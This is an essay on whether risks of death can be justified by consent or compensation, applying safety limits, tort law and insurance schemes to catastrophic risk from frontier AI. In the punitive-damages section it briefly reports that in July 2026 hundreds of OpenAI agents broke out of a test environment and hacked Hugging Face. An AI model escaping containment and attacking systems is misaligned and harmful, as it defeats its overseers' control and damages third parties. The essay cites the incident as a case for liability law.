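The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly requires companies to set criteria in advance. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, explain how they will judge whether each risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The tiers need not include estimates of probability, and the code sets no maximum. A company could therefore follow the procedure and still accept a risk that most Europeans would refuse.

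California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, almost the same number as in HSE's criterion. But the law has no equivalent of HSE's 1 in 5,000 limit.

### OpenAI's testimony in New York

At a New York City Council hearing on the dangers of AI on 5 October 2026, a council member asked whether the risk could be quantified. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI did not know, and said it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%: "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." According to The Indian Express, Dwyer added that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Coxon told the hearing he thought that, on the current path, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI.

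Dwyer's answer is a significant concession. If OpenAI means it, nobody at the company can defend a 1% risk by pointing to the benefits, and Aaronson's 2% Faust parameter is also too high. But Dwyer didn't say whether a risk of 0.1% or one in a million would be acceptable, or name anyone outside the company who would decide whether its case was strong enough. Dwyer was also wrong to add that the percentage "doesn't matter", because the purpose of an extremely strong case would be to show that the percentage is extremely low.

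The existing limits give some idea of how low. Dwyer mentioned no time period, so the table assumes that the 1% covers a decade.

| Limit or estimate | Chance of death for each person per year |
|---|---|
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The plant's neighbours | 1 in 100,000 |
| HSE, limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE, limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% over a decade | about 1 in 1,000 |
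| Hubinger's 10% over a decade | about 1 in 100 |

Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times HSE's limit for the public and 10 times its limit for workers. The risk would therefore exceed the limit for workers even if all 8 billion people had agreed to it and were paid for it. Even if one still accepted Starr's factor of 1,000, multiplying the broadly acceptable level by it would give only 1 in 1,000, which is below Hubinger's estimate.

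These comparisons favor developers because they use individual limits and ignore that everyone would die together. Developers who put the risk far lower than Hubinger does could meet the individual limits. If the risk were one in a million a year, the risk to each person would be broadly acceptable by HSE's standard, but the chance of extinction would still be 800,000 times the limit set by its formula for large accidents.

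Frontier AI also cannot have one risk limit for workers and a lower one for everyone else. A nuclear plant can expose a technician to twenty times the dose it gives a family living nearby. Employees of an AI company chose their jobs, know more than most people about the danger, and in many cases are very well paid. They might reasonably accept a higher risk of death than a Kenyan farmer would. But if their work caused extinction, it would kill the farmer too, so their consent cannot justify a higher limit.

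## Does paying people make it permissible to put them at risk?

Even if a Kenyan farmer never agrees to a risk, somebody could pay him for it. A government that needs a man's field for a road may already take it without his agreement, as long as it pays him what the field is worth. Perhaps a company may likewise expose people to a small chance of death if it pays them enough.

### Why not allow anything, at a price?

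In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary around them, and asks whether others are forbidden to cross it or may do so as long as they compensate that person. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary. If a boy breaks a window and pays for the glass, the glazier and the owner's lost afternoon, he has fully compensated the owner, who seems to have little left to complain about.

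Nozick still thinks this rule would be unfair because of how it divides the gains. Suppose one neighbour would accept the plant's risk for $100 a year and the plant's owner would pay up to $400. If the owner needed the neighbour's consent, they would settle on a price in between. If he can go ahead without it, he owes only $100 in full compensation and keeps the other $300. A court could instead make him pay the price they would have agreed on, but the only good way to find that price is to let them negotiate.

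Nozick also argues from fear. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke his arm and won $2,000 in damages might think the victim was lucky. But if he learned that a stranger might break his arm next month and pay him $2,000 for it, he would spend the month jumping at noises. In a society that allowed assault for a fee, nearly everyone would be afraid, but attackers would pay only the people they attacked. Some boundary crossings don't cause this fear. Nozick says he wouldn't be anxious if he knew someone might take his car for a while and compensate him fully for it.

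This argument is weaker for risks that people hardly notice. Nozick accepts that a low enough probability may cause no fear, and that people who grew up among random dangers might get used to them. But people are used to traffic, which kills over a million a year, so a lack of fear doesn't show that a risk is acceptable.

Some injuries, such as death, are too severe for any payment to make up for. A rule that allowed any fully compensated act would therefore still forbid killing.

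Nozick thinks it may be permissible to go ahead without asking first and pay the victim afterwards, if the activity is very beneficial and does not cause fear. He has in mind cases where nobody can identify the victim in advance, or where finding him would cost more than the activity is worth. He admits that he has no precise rule for when the benefits are great enough. He needs one for cases like the plant. Its owner can't negotiate with a million people, and a 1 in 100,000 risk may not frighten them, but he can't compensate the ten people he kills.

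### Property rules and liability rules

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers a vocabulary for this choice. The law first has to decide who has a right, such as the right to clean air, and then how to protect it. If the plant's neighbours have the right, the law could protect it in three ways:

- under a property rule, the owner may run the plant only if each neighbour sells him her agreement at a price she accepts;
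- under a liability rule, he may run it without her agreement if he pays a sum set by a court or the state;
- if the right is inalienable, he may not run it even if she wants to sell.

The same house can fall under all three. A buyer has to persuade the owner to sell it, the government can take it for a road at an official price, and the owner can't validly sell it while she is too drunk to understand the contract.

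Property rules protect people better, so it may seem strange that the law ever uses anything else. Calabresi and Melamed explain this with a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal plots. Each owner values his plot at $8,000, and each of the 100,000 people in a nearby town would pay $100 to turn the land into a park:

- value to the owners: 1,000 × $8,000 = $8 million;
- value to the town: 100,000 × $100 = $10 million.

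A sale at $9 million would make everyone better off. But each owner can block the sale, so each has a reason to pretend his plot is worth more and hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. If enough of them do, there will be no park. A liability rule avoids this because an official sets the price. But the official may set the price too low for an owner who really is attached to his land, and no one can easily tell him apart from a neighbour who is bluffing.

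Calabresi and Melamed also ask why a thief may not simply pay for what he steals. They answer that he could have made the owner an offer. If he pays only an official's estimate, nothing shows that the thing is worth more to him than to the owner. A driver can't bargain in advance with a pedestrian she will hit by accident, so a liability rule makes more sense for her. Polluters are in between, because they often know whom they will harm, but there may be too many people to negotiate with.

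This has the uncomfortable consequence that a plant's owner can avoid having to ask anyone's permission by endangering more people. If the plant endangered only one family, he would need their agreement, but because it endangers a million people, he may pay an official price instead. The justification for a liability rule is that bargaining is impractical, and a company shouldn't be able to rely on that justification if it made bargaining impractical by choosing a crowded site.

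The law could also give the right to the polluter and let the neighbours stop him if they pay. Calabresi and Melamed describe a factory that burns cheap coal in a rich district, employs poor workers and sells mainly to poor customers. Making the rich residents pay for cleaner coal might be both efficient and fair. Nozick asks whether people living near a manufacturer must compensate him if they forbid him to use a dangerous process, and answers "Surely not." The two answers are compatible if the coal smoke is only unpleasant, but people shouldn't have to pay someone not to endanger their lives.

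### Boomer v. Atlantic Cement

New York's highest court had to choose between these rules in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). Dirt, smoke and vibrations from a cement plant near Albany damaged nearby property, and seven neighbours sued. The trial court put the permanent damage to their property at $185,000, while the company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there.

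Under New York's existing rule, the neighbours in *Boomer* should have been able to close the plant. In an earlier case, a pulp mill worth more than $1 million had polluted a farmer's stream, and the court had stopped the pollution even though the damage cost the farmer little. If the court had followed this property rule in *Boomer*, each of the seven neighbours could have demanded millions of dollars to let the plant stay open.

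Judge Bergan, writing for a four-to-one majority, wanted to avoid closing the plant. He considered giving the company 18 months to find a way to stop the dust, but doubted that any single firm could solve a problem the cement industry had not solved anywhere in the world. Instead, the court ordered the plant to stop unless it paid the neighbours permanent damages, after which it could pollute indefinitely. The payment would also bind anyone who later bought their land.

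Judge Jasen dissented, accusing the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong". He would have given the company the 18 months and then stopped the pollution if it had not found a solution. He pointed out that the company had known about its neighbours when it started production in 1962 and was polluting for its own profit. He also predicted that once it had paid damages, it would have no reason to reduce the dust. Bergan thought the prospect of paying damages would encourage research. They could both be right, since the prospect of damages might influence companies planning new plants, but a company that has already paid for all its future dust saves nothing by producing less.

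A yearly payment would keep the owner's incentive to reduce the risk. Suppose the owner of the plant in the invented example owes $10 million for each death expected that year. The filter that saves eight neighbours a year would cut his yearly bill by $80 million and cost him $5 million a year, so he would install it without being ordered to. If he had already paid a single sum for all future deaths, the filter would still cost him $5 million a year but save him no money.

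The damages also covered only seven people's property losses. Many other people breathed the dust, and Jasen cited evidence linking air pollution to lung cancer, emphysema and asthma. Bergan left that problem to public health agencies. This was sensible for a court, but it means the $185,000 did not compensate anyone for the risk to their health.

Whether the court licensed a wrong depends on whether compensation can make an otherwise wrongful injury permissible. Some philosophers think it can, while others think it repairs the loss but leaves the wrong. A rich man who breaks strangers' arms for fun and sends them generous cheques clearly acts wrongly. But in an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. He does nothing wrong as long as he pays the owner afterwards. Unlike the hiker, who had an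 urgent need and no one to ask, the cement company was running a business and could have asked the seven people affected for their consent. This makes Jasen's charge hard to dismiss.

### The price of a small risk

The plant's owner would need to know how much to pay. The $10 million per death in these examples is a value of a statistical life, which economists often estimate from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death and pays $1,000 more. Ten thousand people in the dangerous job receive an extra $10 million between them, and about one of them dies:

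$1,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = $10 million.

Nobody has agreed to die for $10 million. The figure only describes the rate at which people trade small risks for money. At that rate, the risk to each of the plant's neighbours costs

$10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $100 a year.

Jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so economists compare thousands of workers and try to control for education, industry and other factors. It is difficult to control for everything. In Otway and Cohen's coal-mining example, the safer mines paid better, so a naive reading would suggest that miners accept lower wages in order to face more danger.

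A wage also shows only what the people who took the job would accept. Workers who mind the risk more can look for other jobs, but the plant's neighbours are whoever happens to live nearby. If half of them would accept the risk for $60 and the other half would want $300, paying each person $100 is more than enough for the first half but $200 too little for the second.

The price can't simply be scaled up for larger risks, either. At the same rate, a 1 in 4 chance of death would cost $2.5 million, yet plenty of people who would accept the plant's risk for $100 would refuse that offer. Money is no use to someone who is dead (unless she mainly wants to leave it to her children), and there is a limit to how much it can improve her life while she is alive. Suppose a woman rates death at 0, her present life at 80 and the best life that any amount of money could buy at 100. She gains from accepting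 a probability p of death only if

(1 − p) × 100 > 80,

which means p must be below 20%. No payment could make a 25% risk worthwhile for her. So a value of a statistical life is useful for pricing the plant's emissions, but it says very little about a 10% chance of extinction.

### Paying people and being able to pay them

At $100 each, the plant's neighbours would receive $100 million a year. Its 50 million patients each avoid a 1 in a million chance of death. At the same rate, that is worth $10 to each patient, or $500 million in total. A $2 payment from each patient would cover the neighbours' compensation and leave every patient $8 better off.

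Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. The plant passes this test even if nobody pays the neighbours. It would be a Pareto improvement, one that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, only if the neighbours actually received enough money. Calabresi and Melamed use a Kaldor–Hicks kind of test for efficiency, but they treat fairness as a separate question.

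People often confuse outweighing a harm with compensating the people harmed when they say that a project's benefits "more than compensate" for its harms. A plant that makes medicine does not compensate a neighbour who gets neither medicine nor money from it. Nozick argues that if an airport may stay open despite its noise because flying is worth more than quiet houses, those who benefit should actually pay the homeowners.

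Government analysts could reply that a country carries out thousands of projects, and that people who lose from one will gain from others. This argument might justify not paying for every small nuisance, because working out the payments could easily cost more than the payments. But it is less convincing if the same towns keep getting the plants.

### Payment in advance or after harm

The owner could pay each of the plant's million neighbours $100 a year, or pay $10 million to the family of each neighbour the plant kills. Either would cost him $100 million in an average year.

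Nozick shows that, in theory, people could turn payments for bearing a risk into compensation for deaths, or the reverse. Neighbours who received $100 each could pool the money and give it to the bereaved families. If the families were instead going to receive $10 million each, a neighbour could sell her family's claim in advance to a company that buys many such claims. She would get close to $100 a year while she was alive, and the company would collect the $10 million if the plant killed her.

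The choice between paying people in advance and compensating victims afterwards matters a lot in practice. About 1,800 in every million Americans die of cancer each year. If the plant's emissions caused ten more cancer deaths, nobody could tell which ten, so a family that had to prove the plant caused a death would probably get nothing. Advance payment avoids this problem because everyone exposed receives it. But payments of $100 each would do little to support three orphaned children.

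Contractualists disagree about what the children are owed. Endörfer (2025) argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante version of the theory cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. If the medicine also improved every neighbour's prospects, the owner could justify the plant to each of them beforehand, and it is hard to see why a widow would have a further claim just because her husband was unlucky. Most people would still think the owner owes her something, which counts against relying only on prospects. An ex ante contractualist could answer that the neighbours' prospects would be better still if the plant came with insurance.

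### The Swiss survey

All these calculations assume that money makes people more willing to accept a risk. In 1970 the British social scientist Richard Titmuss claimed that payment could do the opposite, because paying people for something like giving blood undermines their sense of civic duty. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) recounts that the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow instead assumed that a payment would add to people's other reasons.

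When Switzerland needed somewhere to bury nuclear waste, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee went door to door asking people whether they would accept a waste dump in their community, according to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013). About half said yes, although people generally thought the dump might be dangerous and would make their homes less valuable. When the researchers added a yearly payment of about six weeks' average salary to the offer, only 25% said yes. They then offered more money to the people who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

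The most likely explanation is that the offer made people see the decision as whether to sell their safety, rather than whether to do their share for the country, and most of them thought selling was a bad deal. The offer might also have made the dump seem more dangerous. Either way, it made people less willing to consent, so a company that pays people without asking can't assume that they would have agreed.

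A later study gives some support to Jasen's fear that the cement company would treat damages as a fee for polluting. In the study, published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had day-care centres in Haifa fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for extra childcare.

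But other evidence suggests that payment often makes people more willing. In a 2013 review of 19 rewards that organisations had offered to real blood donors, 18 increased donations. South Korea failed for almost two decades to find a site for its less radioactive nuclear waste, then offered the host about 300 billion won, roughly $300 million. Four areas competed for it in votes in November 2005, and Gyeongju won with nearly 90% in favour. Even the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, the proposed site for the dump, voted yes in 1994 after the developer offered it money. The canton around it voted no the following year.

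These were real decisions, whereas the Swiss survey asked about a hypothetical one, so they are better evidence of whether payment can win people over. But a public fund that a town votes to accept may also feel different from cash offered to each resident. In Sweden, SKB avoided the appearance of a bribe by promising about three-quarters of its local investment to the finalist town that did not get the repository.

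Swiss people remain fairly willing to take the waste. *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?*, a survey commissioned by Nagra, the organisation responsible for burying the waste, found that 66% said they would accept a repository. That makes the original 50% less surprising, but it doesn't show how a payment would affect support now.

### Cheap lives and compulsory payments

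Poorer people usually accept less money for the same risk, because each dollar matters more to them. If neighbours with a tenth of the income would accept $10 instead of $100, the plant's owner could save $90 million a year by building beside them. In 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed a memo arguing that the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the poorest countries was impeccable. After it leaked, he said it was meant ironically, but the conclusion does follow if the only test is what people will accept.

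The usual objection is that this exploits the poor, but a poor woman who would rather have the $10 than avoid the risk doesn't benefit from a ban that leaves her with neither the plant nor the money. A better remedy is to require the same payment everywhere. American government agencies already tend to use a single value of a statistical life for rich and poor citizens. If every neighbour had to receive $100, the owner would save nothing by choosing a poor town. Poor towns might still compete hardest for the plant, but their residents would get far more than the minimum they would accept.

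That assumes the residents can say no. A worker who dislikes the pay for a dangerous job can sometimes find another, but a neighbour who receives $100 under a liability rule bears the risk whether or not she wants the money. The seven neighbours in *Boomer* had not agreed to $185,000 either. A payment that people cannot refuse may still be fair, as it often is when a government takes land for a road, but it is not an agreement. Cashing the cheque does not show that they think it is enough, since turning it down would not remove the risk.

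### Harm that nobody can repair

A neighbour killed by the plant can't receive compensation. Payment to her family may make up for her lost wages and acknowledge that she died for other people's benefit, but she still loses forty years of life. Nozick suggests that if nobody can compensate the dead, the next best thing may be to pay everyone at risk while they are alive. This gives the victim something, but $100 is hardly adequate compensation for someone who turns out to be one of the ten people killed.

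The philosopher Madeleine Hayenhjelm takes a different approach in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (2018). She asks whether people could repair the harm, and her Reparability Principle has two versions:

- it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that is irreparable in principle because it would permanently destroy a whole kind of thing;
- it is wrong to impose a risk of harm that money could not make up for but that people could repair, if there would be more of it than they could realistically repair.

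Driving a species to extinction would be an irreparable harm, since no payment or clean-up could bring the species back. Under the other version, if a country can clean only 50 kilometres of coast before the damage becomes permanent, an oil company would not be allowed to risk a spill that would cover 500, even if it could afford to pay every fisherman.

Hayenhjelm wants a principle that would rule out catastrophic risks without stopping progress, and that people could use when unsure about both the facts and the ethics. Reparability has an advantage under such uncertainty, because people can often tell whether a harm such as human extinction could be undone long before they can agree on its probability.

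Applied strictly, though, the principle would rule out too much. It would forbid building a hospital that had a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping out a rare beetle, even if sick people would go untreated without it. Some probabilities must be too small to matter, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold. Refusing a risk can also expose people to another irreparable loss, as when a government bans a risky vaccine during a plague that might kill everyone.

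The principle also handles individual deaths badly. An explosion at the plant that killed a million people would not destroy a kind of thing, since humanity would survive, but it would be far worse than the extinction of a beetle species. If deaths instead count as harm beyond anyone's power to repair, even one is too many, and the principle forbids ambulances because driving them risks killing someone. The principle therefore works best as an extra constraint on the largest risks, alongside another rule for risks like the plant's.

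When a harm cannot be repaired, the people responsible still have duties to the survivors. The plant's owner should support the families of the people he kills, tell them what happened and try to stop it happening again. Human extinction would leave no survivors, so AI developers have to provide whatever they owe people for that risk, whether money or greater safety, while everyone is still alive.

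## Could AI developers compensate the people they put at risk?

Most of the harm AI might do would leave survivors to compensate, and AI companies can afford to pay for much of it. Semafor reported that a California judge gave preliminary approval in 2025 for Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion, partly from its own funds. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), an American solar company wants at least $110 million from Google because AI-written search results allegedly defamed it. Google earns that much in a few hours. Compensation becomes difficult when the damage exceeds the value of the company that caused it.

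### When the damage is bigger than the company

A person or company that can't pay the damages for the harm it might cause is judgment-proof. The usual example is a driver with no savings and no insurance, but a trillion-dollar company is judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion builds an AI system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, perhaps by disabling power grids on several continents:

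- expected harm: $10 trillion × 1/1,000 = $10 billion;
- the most the company can expect to pay: $1 trillion × 1/1,000 = $1 billion.

If the disaster happens, the victims will get at most ten cents for every dollar they lose. The threat of damages also gives the company too little reason to prevent it. A $2 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 billion but the company's own expected losses by only $0.5 billion, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't take it. Such a company also wouldn't care whether the worst case was $1 trillion or $10 trillion, because either would bankrupt it. People who work on AI have other reasons to avoid a disaster, including their own survival, but liability is meant to influence people who need a financial reason.

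The example overstates what the company could pay, because a company can't hand over its stock market value as cash. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that made it worth about $1.1 trillion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had also committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The rest of its value comes from the profits investors hope it will earn, and few investors would still hope for them after it had caused blackouts across several continents. If the victims could collect only the $131.8 billion, the company's expected payment would be about $130 million, or 1.3% of the expected harm.

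A much smaller disaster could also be too expensive for a developer to cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, estimates that an AI catastrophe might do $100 billion of direct damage and cost the wider economy trillions. AIUC has an interest in selling AI insurance, so its estimate may be high. But after paying the bills due within a year, Anthropic would have had only $62 billion of its cash left.

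### What insurers will cover

Drivers solve this problem with insurance, but Anthropic has told investors that it may not be able to. In its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October before selling its shares, Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". It added that it might fail to get some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms or at all, "leaving us exposed to potentially significant uninsured losses". National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the passage.

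Four nonprofits that sued five AI developers on 12 November cited the same warning from a filing made two days earlier, according to Athrappully (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* shows that the warning was already in the October document.

The warning is plausible, although lawyers write these passages to cover anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic may not have measured what insurers could pay. US property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion of capital, a tenth of the damage in the example, and they also need it for other claims, such as those from hurricanes and car crashes. The "us" in the passage is Anthropic, whose shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so in a large enough disaster most of the uninsured losses would fall on the public.

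The insurance on sale today is tiny by comparison. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that no such cover exists.

Insurers can cover a million cars because the cars don't all crash on the same day. But thousands of businesses may rely on one AI model, and a single flaw in it could harm all their customers at once. In *The coverage gap*, aicentral quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but worries about thousands of claims arriving together.

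Some insurers are therefore preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they can also reduce what victims receive. If a shop's robot injures a customer and the shop's policy excludes AI, the customer can collect only what the shop itself can pay.

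Although insurers have permission to exclude AI, Bloomberg Law describes the rollout of exclusions so far as limited. AIUC found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that don't mention it. Many victims of ordinary AI accidents can therefore probably still claim, under policies whose prices mostly don't reflect the risk. Insurers are unlikely to keep offering those terms if the claims grow.

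### Ways to make developers pay more

Several proposals would make developers bear more of the cost.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who can claim | Harm above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer's insurer, out of premiums | Victims who can show that the developer is liable | The developer pays until it is bankrupt |
| Punitive damages after near misses | The developer | Victims of the near miss | Victims of a later catastrophe get nothing extra |
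| Industry pool | All the developers | Victims of any member | Victims depend on what the company at fault has left |
| Price–Anderson Act (nuclear power) | The plant's insurer, then the owners of all reactors | People harmed by a nuclear accident | Congress decides whether to pay |

The best reason to make developers buy insurance is that insurers would then want them to be careful. The Institute for Law & AI compares this to fire insurance. A homeowner has little reason to count the benefit to her neighbours when she fireproofs her house, but a company that insures the whole street does. AI insurers also often test a system before they set a price, which gives the developer something like an outside audit.

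It is hard to decide how much insurance the law should require. Developers could buy $50 million of insurance, but that would hardly change their reasons to prevent a $10 trillion disaster. Nobody could sell them $10 trillion of insurance, so requiring that much would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban because they think an activity nobody will insure is too dangerous to allow. But insurers also turn down risks because they have no data, so a refusal doesn't show that the risk is large.

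**Punitive damages.** In 2024 Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed charging developers for the catastrophe before it happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, to reflect the risk that nobody could insure. In the example, $9 billion of the expected harm never reaches the company. Suppose the same system also has a 1 in 50 chance of a minor failure that does $100 million of damage. The court could charge the company

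$9 billion ÷ 1/50 = $450 billion

for the minor failure. Taking both possibilities together, the company now expects to pay for the whole $10 billion of catastrophic risk, and it has a strong reason to reduce it.

One possible such case occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Athrappully reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Under Weil's approach, Hugging Face could claim more than the cost of repairing its systems, because the same failure might have done far more damage elsewhere.

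The proposal depends on a near miss happening before the catastrophe. A trillion-dollar company can pay the right amount only if near misses are at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe, and the ratio would have to be higher if the company couldn't turn its shares into cash. The court also has to estimate both probabilities, and a small mistake could change the award by hundreds of billions of dollars.

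American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual loss, and $450 billion is 4,500 times $100 million. But in 1993 it upheld an award of 526 times the loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Finally, the money would make the victims of the minor failure extremely rich, while everyone else exposed to the catastrophe would receive only a more careful developer, which could be worth a lot to them but is prevention rather than compensation.

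**Industry pools.** Developers could also agree, or the law could require, that all of them pay if any of them causes a disaster. Six companies paying $50 billion each would raise $300 billion, or 3% of the damage in the example. They could promise more, but a disaster caused by one AI company would probably wreck the share prices of the other five, leaving them less able to pay. Each member would also have less reason to be careful, because it would pay only a sixth of the bill for a disaster it caused. On the other hand, the careful members would have a good reason to watch a careless one, and they understand its work better than any insurer does. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants.

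**State backing and capped liability.** The nuclear operators were already in a pool of this kind. When Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act in 1957, insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, so the government promised another $500 million. Private companies now provide nearly all the money. Each plant has about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident cost more than that, reactor owners would have to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each American reactor. The total is about $16 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress has undertaken to consider further help but has not promised a particular sum. Reactor owners have never had to make these contributions, since insurers paid only about $71 million over Three Mile Island.

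In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) see an advantage in this arrangement because victims could get their money quickly. But they point out that limiting liability doesn't limit the damage. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen (about $190 billion), including the clean-up, which is almost 12 times what the American scheme could pay. Japan had set no limit on the operator's liability, but the operator couldn't pay either, and the state had to rescue it.

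Kierans and colleagues suggest that a limit on liability could encourage AI developers to accept strict safety standards. The bargain needs care. Under a $16 billion cap, the company in the example would expect to pay

$16 billion × 1/1,000 = $16 million,

compared with $1 billion if it simply went bankrupt. Congress would have removed most of an incentive that was already too weak, so inspectors would have to do nearly all the work of keeping the system safe.

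A government could instead promise to cover the $9 trillion that the company couldn't pay, and charge the company $9 billion for the promise. Victims would then get their money, and the company would face the full cost of the risk. Nine trillion dollars is nearly two years of American federal revenue, but the United States could borrow that much. Officials would still have to estimate the probability, and they might not want to spend American taxes on victims in Kenya. Some people in the industry have already called for a government backstop, but without a proper charge, taxpayers would cover the losses while shareholders kept the profits.

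### The cost of paying everyone in advance

Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so developers can only pay people beforehand or prevent the catastrophe. Insurance doesn't change this, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer could therefore sell a policy against extinction for a dollar, and such a low premium wouldn't discourage developers from taking the risk.

Weil's method still works in principle, since the company pays while everyone is alive. At $10 million per death, the value used for the plant, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion. If a near miss had a 1 in 10 chance of happening first, the court would charge the company $800 billion when one occurred. But a 10% chance of extinction would have an expected cost of $8,000 trillion, which no company could pay, no matter how many near misses the charge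 was spread across.

Paying people directly becomes impossible almost as quickly. At the same value per death, compensating everyone for a one-in-a-million annual risk would take $10 per person, or $80 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion annualized, so the company couldn't afford the payments even if it had no other costs. If it gave away all its shares, valued at the offer price, each person on Earth would get a one-time payment worth about $140.

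If the risk is roughly 1 in 100 a year, as Hubinger estimates, developers would owe each person $100,000 a year. The total would be $800 trillion a year, about seven times the world's annual economic output. Even that would be too little, because people want more than 10,000 times as much money to accept 10,000 times the risk.

Poorer people would accept less, but paying them less would treat their lives as cheaper, which is the problem the plant's owner faced. It would be better for developers to offer a share in the benefits of AI instead of cash. A new medicine, for example, could be worth far more to people than it costs to copy.

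### What developers have promised

No leading developer appears to have offered to pay people for bearing the risk. The closest idea is the "windfall clause", which researchers in Oxford proposed in 2020. Under this clause, an AI company that was still fairly small would sign a contract to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's output.

OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and profit above the caps was to go to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it dropped the caps, and the nonprofit instead received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion. The nonprofit said it would begin by spending $25 billion on health and on protection against the dangers of AI. Some of that money may well help people in poor countries, but the nonprofit chooses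 whom to help, and the Kenyan farmer has no claim to any of it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the public as well as its shareholders. But under Delaware law only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce that duty, and at a company of Anthropic's size they need at least $2 million of its stock between them. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is generous, but they will decide who receives it.

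*Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed $200 million in its share prospectus to studying economic disruption with governments. That is 2.5 cents for each person alive, and it will fund research rather than go to them. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company also set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for ordinary investors. Those investors had to buy the shares, so this was not compensation.

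People could instead receive free shares through a public fund that holds stock in every AI company and pays everyone a dividend. The fund would have little control over the risk, however. The Tech Portal explains that holders of Anthropic's public shares can't outvote either its co-founders or the trust that elects most of its directors. The fund might even make people more eager to take the risk, since they would get larger dividends if the companies grew faster.

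People in many countries already have free access to chatbots, but the companies can withdraw it at any time. More than 2 billion people don't use the internet, and the leading American developers don't offer their products in China.

Governments can make payments more secure than companies can, but not completely secure. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's highest court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. In 2021 Sam Altman proposed taxing land and large companies, with the companies paying in shares, and dividing the proceeds among American adults. He thought each might receive $13,500 a year within a decade. But American adults are only about 3% of the people at risk from AI. To include the rest, governments would need a treaty, or a company would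 have to bind itself to a fund that foreigners could sue.

### Benefits that come with a risk nobody can refuse

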